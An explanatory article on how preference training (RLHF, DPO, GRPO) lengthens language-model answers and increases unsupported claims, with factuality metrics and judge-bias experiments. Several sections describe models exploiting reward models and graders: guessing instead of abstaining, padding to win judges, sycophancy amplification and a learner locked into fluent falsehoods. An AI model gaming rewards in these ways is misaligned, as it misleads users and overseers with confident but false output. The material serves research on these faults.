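# Verbosity Bias and Hallucination in Preference-Trained Language Models, and Remedies in the Preference Data

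## How preference training works, and how length and unsupported claims are measured

Preference training is a late stage in building a large language model, in which developers adjust the model using comparisons between answers. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus (pretraining) and has usually been trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). A rater, who can be a person or another language model, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then makes answers like the marked one more probable. Model raters are cheap. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) paid about $0.05 per comparison, roughly a fifteenth of an earlier estimate for human raters.

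Answers often get longer with this training, and models can make claims they can't support, which most people call hallucination. To address these faults, some researchers change the training algorithm. Others change the data, for instance by adding a rationale, a written explanation of why one answer was preferred to the other.

### One preference pair, two routes

In an invented example, the prompt is "Tell me about Marie Curie." The first answer reads: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics and the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and died in 1934." The second gives the same facts and adds that she married Pierre Curie, discovered polonium, discovered radium, taught at the Sorbonne, had three daughters, patented her process for isolating radium and was elected to the French Academy of Sciences. The last three additions are false, but a rater in a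 hurry prefers the second answer.

The resulting preference pair consists of the prompt, the longer answer marked as chosen and the shorter one marked as rejected. It doesn't record why the rater preferred the longer answer, which may have been for the mention of polonium or just for the length.

The older route from such pairs to a trained model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, usually a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number r for a prompt and an answer. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer:

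P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves the probability unchanged. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs. For the Curie pair, that loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.31 when the longer answer leads by one point. Any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers, including length, can produce this lead.

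In the second stage the policy, the language model in training, writes fresh answers. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy's weights to raise this quantity:

average reward r(x, y) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer that the policy wrote, π_θ the policy and π_ref the model it started from. The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model. To compute it, one takes the policy's own answers, divides each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalizes drift. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate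 only for text similar to its training data, and an unrestrained policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to skip the reward model. For any reward function, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective has a known form: the starting model's probability for an answer, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that expression for r gives β times the logarithm of π_θ/π_ref, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so the extra term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

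L_DPO = − average of log σ( β log( π_θ(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ) )

The average runs over all preference pairs. In each pair, x is the prompt, y_c is the chosen answer and y_r is the rejected one. The policy with weights θ gives answer y probability π_θ(y | x), and the frozen starting model gives it probability π_ref(y | x). The symbols β and σ have the same meanings as above.

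At the start of DPO, the policy and the starting model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the Curie pair again has a loss of 0.69. Each update raises the longer answer's probability and lowers the shorter one's, with larger changes for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. As *Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the policy generates no new answers during this training, which saves work that PPO requires. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the word pieces that models read and write), so the loss is sensitive to length.

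### Verbosity bias and length growth

Verbosity bias is the tendency of a rater, judge or reward model to favour the longer of two answers of equal quality. Length growth is the increase in the average answer length of the policy, the model being trained, during preference training.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured length growth in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. On WebGPT, a set of open-ended questions with human preferences, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 after PPO. Raters' bias toward longer answers could cause this growth, but the growth alone doesn't prove bias, because the algorithm may contribute and raters may have had good reasons to prefer the fuller answers.

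There are often good reasons to prefer a longer response. Someone asking how to appeal a parking fine is better off if the answer includes the deadline and the address, and Singhal and colleagues accept that optimising for length may be legitimate where it adds information. Often the prompt doesn't make clear how long the response should be. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which a few sentences or several pages could satisfy, depending on whether the user is listening to a voice assistant or reading on a laptop.

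Measuring verbosity bias therefore requires some way to establish that two answers are equal in quality. Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred longer pieces of creative writing, but they didn't treat this alone as bias because the longer pieces might have been better. They instead compared GPT-4's choices with human choices, which measures disagreement with people, who have their own leanings, and reveals little about quality itself. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses pairs constructed to have a known difference in quality. Fifty pair an answer with an expansion that adds words but no new facts, and others pair a complete answer with a truncated one. A judge that responds only to length picks the longer text in both kinds of pair, while one that responds only to quality prefers the complete answer to the truncated one but gives no credit for padding.

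### Counting claims in long answers

An unsupported claim is a statement that is false or that the available evidence does not back. This definition is broader than some uses of "hallucination". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the word for plausible falsehoods, and they note that it also commonly refers to output that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt.

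The wider sense suits what checkers can establish. In *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), annotators compared 320 claims from model answers with Google Search results. They found support for 55% and a contradiction for only 2.8%, and the results were inconclusive for the rest. Song and colleagues therefore put contradicted and unresolved claims in one "unsupported" class, which will include some true statements that the search failed to confirm.

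Factual precision is the share of an answer's factual claims that are supported. The standard measure is *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). They asked models for biographies, split each one into short statements containing one piece of information, and checked every statement against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58% at the time. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version, whose best variants came within two percentage points of the human scores.

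Min and colleagues acknowledge that precision skips prompts the model declines to answer, weighs every claim equally and ignores omissions. One of their examples is an accurate biography of Mary I of England that leaves out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. The measure is also easy to exploit. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, point out that a model could score very highly by making only the statement it is most confident in, and *Core* (2024) suggests that obvious or repeated facts may also inflate the score.

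A small drop in precision can also mean a large increase in the number of errors a reader sees. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), precision for biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at around 500. If the number of claims rises in proportion to the number of words, the longer biography contains between eight and nine times as many unsupported claims.

F1@K also gives credit for the number of true facts. It originated with SAFE, an automatic checker that looks claims up on Google, and LongFact, its companion set of prompts on 38 topics. With S supported and N unsupported claims in an answer, the version in *VERISCORE* is:

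- precision P = S / (S + N)
- recall R = S / K, capped at 1
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

K is the number of supported facts beyond which the reader gains nothing more. The two Curie answers show how much depends on it.

| Measure | Short answer | Long answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported claims | 5 of 5 | 9 of 12 |
| Unsupported claims | 0 | 3 |
| Factual precision | 100% | 75% |
| F1@5 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
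| F1@10 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The longer answer has lower precision but a higher F1@10. If K is 5 instead of 10, its F1 is lower too. There is no agreed value for K. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims that models produce in each domain, while Huang and Chen use 100. Huang and Chen's recall formula also counts false claims as well as true ones, which raises the longer answer's F1@10 to 0.86.

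Neither version measures whether the facts are the ones a reader needs. To measure this, *Beyond Precision* (2026) compiles a reference list of relevant facts from retrieved documents and calculates how much of the list an answer covers. All these scores also depend on how the software splits text into claims. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split one remark about a museum into four overlapping claims, the first of which was that Longwood House is a place.

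### Short answers and abstentions

Many training studies use a simpler test, *TriviaQA*, for which Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected 95,000 questions and answers from trivia enthusiasts. Researchers typically score a model by exact match, giving it one point if its answer is the same text as the reference and none otherwise. Some, as in *MEMEN* (2017), add an F1 score for partial overlap with the reference. This F1 score is a different measure from F1@K.

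Exact match is easy to run and hard to dispute, but it checks only one fact. If a model is asked where Marie Curie was born, the answer "Warsaw" earns the point. A strict scorer fails a full paragraph containing that word, while a lenient one that searches for "Warsaw" passes the paragraph regardless of what else it says. This is still a problem because modern systems often answer even narrow questions at length, as *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Nguyen and colleagues considered TriviaQA saturated, meaning too easy to separate the models of the time.

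Exact match also scores both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of grading, which most benchmarks use, is a main reason hallucination persists through the later stages of training.

SimpleQA, a benchmark introduced by Wei and colleagues, grades answers to 4,326 short questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, and almost never declined. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-4o leads 38.4 to 35.0 on SimpleQA's combined score, which is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted ones. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this score can still reward guessing, and suggest subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer. With a one-point penalty, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads with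 −7.2 to GPT-4o's −22.6.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses that one-point penalty for its main index. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including those it declined. GPT-5 at high effort had 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about half of all questions wrongly.

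A model can lower its hallucination rate without learning new facts by declining to answer more often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of questions, but 30.0% of Llama's responses were hallucinations, compared with 58.7% of Gemma's, because Llama declined more often. Refusing every question is not a solution, though a model that did so would have scored 0 on Jackson and colleagues' index and placed fourth among their 36 models.

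Results for short answers may not fully carry over to long ones, a question Wei and colleagues leave open. Min and colleagues found that, in the biographies they checked, claims near the end were much less accurate than claims near the beginning. This is a reason for caution, because one-line answers are too short to show such a decline.

### Win rates and length control

For general quality, researchers mostly report a win rate, which is how often a judge, now usually a strong language model, prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed baseline. AlpacaEval, a widely used version, has 805 prompts. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) examined a set-up in which GPT-4 Turbo was both baseline and judge, and showed how easily length changes the win rate. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3%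 when told to give as much detail as possible.

Their remedy is the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers the model) = σ( model term + length term + instruction term )

The model term captures the general difference between the model and the baseline, and the instruction term captures how hard each prompt is. The length term is a fitted coefficient times tanh(d), where d is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation. The tanh function flattens out, so a huge difference counts for little more than a large one. Setting the length term to zero after fitting, and averaging the predicted probabilities over all prompts, narrows GPT-4 Turbo's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

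The correction has two weaknesses. First, a model's developers could cut its bad answers to a few characters so that the regression attributes the losses to short length. Dubois and colleagues raised a score from 3.7 to 25.9 this way, and a safeguard in the fitting reduced it only to 12.2. Second, and more important for comparing remedies, the regression doesn't account for the content of the extra words. If a model's longer answers win because they include more true and useful facts, the regression can attribute some of that advantage to length, just as it does with padding.

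Dubois and colleagues found that the method raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. This is evidence about what voters like, and the researchers point out that voters may attend to surface features more than to factuality.

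## What the mathematics of the training objectives predicts

The RLHF objective can turn raters' slight preference for longer answers into a strong bias in the policy. Training may also lengthen answers when raters have no such preference, because of how the loss sums or averages over tokens. Longer answers usually contain more errors, even if each claim is as reliable as before.

### How a small bonus for length grows

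Since the RLHF optimum is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), the odds between a longer and a shorter answer are:

π*(long) / π*(short) = π_ref(long) / π_ref(short) × exp( (r_long − r_short) / β )

Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reward model scores the longer one 0.1 points higher. With β = 0.05, the exponent 0.1/β is 2, so training multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e², or about 7.4. If the policy wrote the two answers equally often before training, it writes the longer one 88% of the time afterward.

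A bonus that small is hard to notice in preference data, because under the Bradley-Terry formula raters pick the longer answer in only 52.5% of comparisons. With β = 1, the policy would also write the longer answer 52.5% of the time, so the amplification in this example comes entirely from the small β. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore produce different policies if their rewards differ in scale.

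The same formula also predicts average length. If the starting policy's answer lengths follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, each extra token adds b to the reward, and nothing else in the reward varies with length, then the optimal policy's average length is higher by b·s²/β. With a bonus of 0.1 per 100 tokens, β = 0.05 and a standard deviation of 50 tokens, answers grow by an average of 50 tokens. With a standard deviation of 100 tokens, they grow by 200.

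Variation in the starting policy matters for other behaviours too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which studies models' tendency to agree with users, shows that the shift nearly vanishes when the starting policy almost always or almost never shows the behaviour. If a policy writes the longer answer 1% of the time, the factor of 7.4 raises this to only 7%.

The sycophancy analysis also shows that average reward can be misleading, because the optimum depends on the average of exp(r/β). Suppose every short answer scores 1.0, while half of the long ones score 0.8 and the other half 1.15. The long answers average only 0.975. With β = 0.05, training still multiplies the odds of a long answer by about ten, because the policy can concentrate on the long answers that the reward model rates highest.

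These predictions assume that training reaches the exact optimum, which real runs may not do. The formula also treats a bias and a real advantage the same way. If the shorter answer in the original example gets 0.15 points for being more accurate, it leads by 0.05 overall, and training cuts the odds of the longer answer to 37% of their starting value.

### Adding up tokens in DPO

DPO is designed to reach the same optimum, so it can also amplify a length bias in the preference pairs. Two research groups argued in 2024 that its loss introduces a length bias of its own. DPO's implicit reward, β times the logarithm of π_θ/π_ref, is summed over an answer's tokens. Leaving β aside, a 100-token answer with an average log-ratio of +0.02 per token scores 2.0, while a 50-token answer with a higher average of +0.03 scores only 1.5.

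Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, say that DPO overestimates the reward when the chosen answer is the longer one and underestimates it when the chosen answer is shorter. They write the gradient of the loss for one pair as:

−β · σ(−Δ) · [ ∇ log π_θ(y_c | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_r | x) ]

Δ is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the model's weights. The longer answer contributes more token terms to the gradient. They conclude from this that DPO learns too much from long chosen answers and too little from short ones, which makes the policy verbose.

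The algebra is exact, but the step from it to verbosity is an intuition, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. The factor σ(−Δ) works against that step because it shrinks as Δ grows. With β = 0.1, Δ is 0.05 and the factor is 0.488 if the 100-token answer is the chosen one. If the 50-token answer is the chosen one, Δ is −0.05 and the factor is 0.512, so that pair gets slightly more weight. The larger number of token terms may outweigh this difference, but the formula alone doesn't show that it does.

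The derivation of DPO implies that if the pairs follow the Bradley-Terry formula, cover every possible answer and are unlimited in number, a policy that fits them perfectly reaches the RLHF optimum whatever the answers' lengths. Summation therefore doesn't move the optimum, but it can affect the course of training, which matters because real runs are short and use limited data.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, differentiate the loss with respect to the probability of each complete answer and find that its sensitivity to each is inversely proportional to that answer's probability. Long answers have tiny probabilities because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each below one. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 100-token answer is 2^50 (about 10^15) times less probable than a 50-token answer,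 and the loss is more sensitive to its probability by the same factor.

They infer that when the chosen answer is longer, DPO pushes the policy strongly towards it. When the rejected answer is longer, DPO suppresses it, but this doesn't necessarily make the shorter chosen answer more likely, because the probability could go to other answers. They think this asymmetry produces verbosity.

The derivatives are correct, but training adjusts the model's weights, not the probabilities of whole answers. A small change in the weights changes an answer's probability by an amount proportional to that probability. The tiny probability therefore cancels the huge sensitivity, which leaves the gradient that Lu and colleagues give, in which both answers have the same factor. The ratio of 10^15 does not measure how strongly training favours the longer answer. The rest of the argument is informal. Liu, Bai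 and colleagues say only that a longer chosen answer is "highly likely" to be the less probable one and that the model then "tends" to generate it.

Both groups propose corrections and report shorter answers after training with them. SamPO, from Lu and colleagues, samples the same number of tokens from each answer. In the example it would count 50 from each, giving the longer answer about 1.0 and the shorter one 1.5. LD-DPO, from Liu, Bai and colleagues, gives full weight to tokens up to the length of the shorter answer and a weight α, between 0 and 1, to the rest. If α is 0.5 for both the policy and the starting model, the two answers tie at 1.5. Neither correction depends on what the extra tokens contain, so both discount useful facts along with padding.

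### Dividing by length in GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm often used on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. For each question, the policy generates a group of answers, and a checker gives each one a reward, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in answers with a negative advantage.

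The original GRPO averages over the tokens within each answer before averaging over the group, so it divides each answer's contribution by its length. The table compares this with dividing by a constant, for a group of two correct and two wrong answers.

| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Push per token, divided by length | Push per token, divided by 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, short | 100 | +1 | +0.0100 | +0.001 |
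| Correct, long | 400 | +1 | +0.0025 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, short | 100 | −1 | −0.0100 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, long | 400 | −1 | −0.0025 | −0.001 |

Dividing by length penalises each token of the long wrong answer a quarter as much as each token of the short one. It also favours short correct answers over long ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, show that the objective should not include this division, because the gradient of the expected reward adds up the contributions of an answer's tokens without averaging them. Dividing by length amounts to training the policy on a different reward, which penalises a wrong answer less the longer it is.

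Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, divides by a constant such as the maximum number of tokens. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the drawback is a noisier gradient.

The problem also occurs in PPO code. Liu, Chen and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO, and all five divided the loss by answer length even though PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every text block has the same length and the division does no harm.

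Whether average length rises depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts longer answers when accuracy is low and shorter ones when it is high. It suggests that this effect is "not very significant" in GRPO, because contributions from correct and wrong answers roughly balance, but larger in GSPO, a variant that uses the likelihood of the whole answer.

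*Cliff* (2026) concludes that GRPO lengthens answers only when correct ones are longer than wrong ones. It measures the pressure to lengthen by multiplying each answer's advantage by its length and summing the results. For example, two correct answers of 300 tokens each and two wrong ones of 200 give +200, and swapping the lengths gives −200. But this sum omits GRPO's division by length, so it describes training closer to Dr. GRPO and doesn't refute the argument about original GRPO.

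A few measurements fit that argument without establishing it. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones when researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO, though harder questions could also explain this. In a more direct comparison, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) used a simpler training method and found that learning from both correct and wrong answers led to longer outputs than learning from correct answers alone. *R²PO* (2026) reported a small change. After 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers to 100 school mathematics problems had grown from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones stayed at 212.

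This mechanism can occur without a biased rater. The checker in the example ignores length completely, so better preference data would not remove the effect.

### More claims, more errors

Suppose an answer makes 10 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true. The chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. With 30 claims, that chance is 79%, and the expected number of false claims rises from 0.5 to 1.5. Expected factual precision is 95% in both cases. Longer answers can therefore expose readers to more errors even if the model is equally reliable per claim.

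Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. If errors cluster, for instance because the model has confused two people with the same name, fewer answers contain an error but those that do contain several, so the expected number of errors per answer stays the same. Reliability may also fall as an answer goes on, as Min and colleagues found in biographies. If the last 20 claims are only 90% reliable, the chance of at least one error is 93%, and the expected number of errors is 2.5. But repetition and politeness can lengthen an answer without adding new claims.

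Some of these errors originate in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues use the pretrained model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a threshold probability, and false otherwise. They prove that the model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus some correction terms. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, the bound depends on the fraction of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays do, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

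The bound holds even if the training data contain no errors, but only for calibrated models, whose probabilities match actual frequencies. Pretraining encourages calibration, but later training can make a model less calibrated. A model can also avoid these errors by saying "I don't know" whenever it lacks the answer, so preference training could in principle remove them.

### When guessing pays

The usual grading discourages abstaining, because an abstention earns no more than a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined were graded this way, with no credit for "I don't know".

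One proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in each question, give one point for a right answer and zero for abstaining, and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is above t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right would lose one point on average, so the model should abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea in training and finds that moderate rewards for abstaining can significantly reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

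The proof concerns graders who know the right answer. Raters in preference training often don't, which can make the incentive stronger. For example, a rater might add one point for every claim that looks right, subtract one for every falsehood they notice, and notice 20% of falsehoods. A claim with a 30% chance of being true would then have an expected value of 0.30 + 0.56 − 0.14, or +0.72. A claim that is certainly false would lower the expected score only if the rater noticed more than half of all falsehoods.

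Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, model a learner that could keep producing falsehoods even when truth earns more. The learner chooses between a fluent falsehood, which the reward model approves with probability p_F, and a truthful answer that may be less fluent, which it approves with probability p_T. The learner wrongly assumes that these probabilities add up to one. It therefore has a single belief θ, its estimate of how often fluent falsehoods win approval, and takes 1 − θ as the figure for truth. If it currently produces falsehoods a fraction q of the time, the belief that best fits its experience is:

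θ = q · p_F + (1 − q) · (1 − p_T)

The learner prefers the fluent falsehood whenever θ is above 0.5. Suppose the reward model approves 80% of truthful answers (p_T = 0.8) and 60% of fluent falsehoods (p_F = 0.6). A learner that starts by giving falsehoods half the time arrives at θ = 0.40 and switches to truthful answers. One that starts by giving them 80% of the time arrives at θ = 0.52 and keeps giving them. The threshold is a starting share of 75% falsehoods. Truth is the only stable outcome if p_T is above 0.5 and p_F is below 0.5. A learner without the mistaken assumption would choose truth whenever p_T exceeds p_F.

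Xu and colleagues assume this confusion rather than derive it from RLHF or DPO. Their model also fits separate approvals of single answers better than preference pairs. If raters compare the truthful answer directly with the fluent falsehood, one must win, so the two probabilities add up to one. The learner's assumption is then correct, so the trap disappears. The trap can return if raters compare each kind of answer with other alternatives.

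### What the derivations leave open

The size of each effect in real training depends on quantities that the mathematics doesn't determine. For amplification, these include how much reward a real reward model gives for extra length and how close the policy gets to the optimum before training stops. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which applies the same odds argument to biases caused by raters' state, leaves open how large the effect is in actual RLHF systems. For DPO, the size depends on how much summation influences a short run on limited data. The effect of dividing by length changes during training as the policy gets more answers right, and the number of added errors depends on how reliable the added claims are.

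Several of these causes can operate in the same training run, so experiments need to vary one at a time, for example by training on pairs whose answers are equally long or by changing only the divisor in the loss.

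## Tests of what raters, judges and reward models prefer

The simplest experiments involve no policy training. Researchers change an answer's length or tone, keep its content as constant as they can, and see whether the verdict of the rater, judge or reward model changes.

### Human raters and confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make models answer in an assertive or a cautious tone. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

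| Tone | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Assertive answers contained errors about twice as often as cautious ones, but crowdworkers flagged assertive answers less than a third as often. Among answers written with no instruction on tone, crowdworkers flagged about a fifth as many as the researchers did, close to the detection rate assumed for the invented rater in the previous section. Crowdworkers had little time to check. They were paid £0.60 per pair and earned a median of just over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

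The researchers' own figures are rough because they rest on about 60 answers per tone and the researchers knew what they were looking for. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims, so the model may have been no more reliable per claim.

Preference pairs usually record only an overall verdict, so it matters how much errors affect that verdict. In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group mark errors and another score the same answers from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The regression behind these results may understate how much raters care about accuracy, because it used crowdworkers' error marks, which miss most errors. Scores also rose with length until answers became repetitive.

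*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied the length of a model's explanations and how much uncertainty they expressed. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations that included "I am not sure" made them less confident. Raters who pick the answer that seems more trustworthy would therefore tend to pick long, unhedged answers.

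People may not notice that this has happened. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged claims with the help of retrieved passages or a model's explanations. Their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong. However, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the style of an explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy.

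### Padding and judge models

*Judging the Judges* tested five judge models on its padded and truncated pairs. The shorter answers in the padded pairs averaged 64 words and the longer ones 178. The padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer text minus the share in which it chose the shorter, so a judge that always declared a tie would score zero.

| Judge | Padding score, plain prompt | Padding score, step-by-step prompt | Chose complete answer over truncated one, plain prompt |
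| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

With a plain prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models favoured longer text even when the extra words added nothing. GPT-4o and Claude didn't, but they still recognised the complete answers.

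The differences between judges are less certain than they look in the table. With only 50 padded pairs, Claude's −0.12 means it chose the shorter text six more times than the longer one, which could be chance. In 16 pairs, the model that wrote the expansions made the text shorter, so the longer text was the original. The tests date from April to June 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

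Asking a judge to reason step by step is a common way to improve its verdicts. It raised Claude's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, from 58.0% to 65.2%. But it also made both Claude and GPT-4o more likely to choose the padded answers, so a prompt that makes a judge agree more often with people doesn't necessarily reduce verbosity bias.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges respond to the amount of information in an answer, and to length only because longer answers usually contain more of it. They treat an answer's quality as the sum of two parts. "Desirability" covers correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and doesn't depend on length. "Information mass" is the amount of information, measured by conditional entropy.

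One test used GPT-4 as the judge and GPT-4's ordinary answers as the baseline. Answers pasted three times over, which were longer but added no information, lost to the originals more often than they won. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. Answers to prompts that asked for detail won 65.8% of comparisons, while answers to prompts that asked for brevity won 16.0%.

These results make a pure preference for length unlikely in GPT-4. They don't contradict the results for Llama and Gemini, which are different judges and were tested with padding that elaborated on the answer instead of going off topic. But the sum of two parts is an assumption, and entropy doesn't measure truth, so an invented date can add as much information mass as a real one.

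### The case for preferring detail

The raters may be right to prefer detail. Hu and colleagues also asked people to judge the GPT-4 answers, and they preferred detail too. The detailed answers won 61.6% of comparisons with the baseline and the concise ones won 10.8%, so people penalised brevity even more than GPT-4 did.

The length-controlled win rate for the concise answers was 35.2%, more than 24 points above the win rate from human votes. Hu and colleagues consider this gap a fault in the metric. One would also expect a gap because the metric estimates the result at equal lengths, while the human voters saw answers of unequal length.

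Hu and colleagues then compared each answer with a baseline answer from the same 200-word length band. Among human voters, the concise answers' win rate rose to 29.6% and the detailed answers' fell to 56.0%. Differences in length, or in the information that comes with it, therefore explain a good part of the original gap in win rates.

This objection is strong against any test where the longer answer contains more information. For example, their finding that ten reward models all scored detailed answers above ordinary ones, and ordinary ones above concise ones, doesn't establish bias. The objection is weaker for padding, which gives the reader nothing new. Readers who want detail also presumably want it to be true, and the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment were poor at recognising whether it was.

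Asking raters more specific questions might reduce their bias toward longer answers. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) compared existing preference datasets. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 gave only an overall preference, the preferred answers were on average 36% longer than the others. The difference was only 13% in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 first scored truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following separately. Zhang and colleagues think the separate scores may explain why biases are weaker in UltraFeedback, but the two datasets also have different prompts and answers.

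### Reward models and the length of correct answers

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoid much of the dispute over detail by using school mathematics, where a longer solution need not be more correct. For each question they collected a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184) and a verbose rewrite of the correct one (477). They counted how often five reward models scored either correct version above the incorrect solution. A reward model unaffected by length should do equally well with both.

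The oldest of the five models, a DeBERTa from 2023, picked the correct solution 49.5% of the time when that solution was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. The first figure is no better than chance, so the second can't reflect an ability to check the mathematics. The model seems to have rewarded the extra words, or something else the rewriting changed. The triplets didn't pair a verbose wrong solution with a concise correct one, but the wrong one would probably have won just as easily.

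The four newer models instead did worse when the correct solutions were verbose. AllenAI's reward model scored 81.2% with concise correct solutions and 56.2% with verbose ones, and the scores of three Skywork models fell by between 7.5 and 13.9 points. The developers of these models had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this overcorrected. The quality of the rewrites could also explain some of the drop, since a model with only 8 billion parameters produced them.

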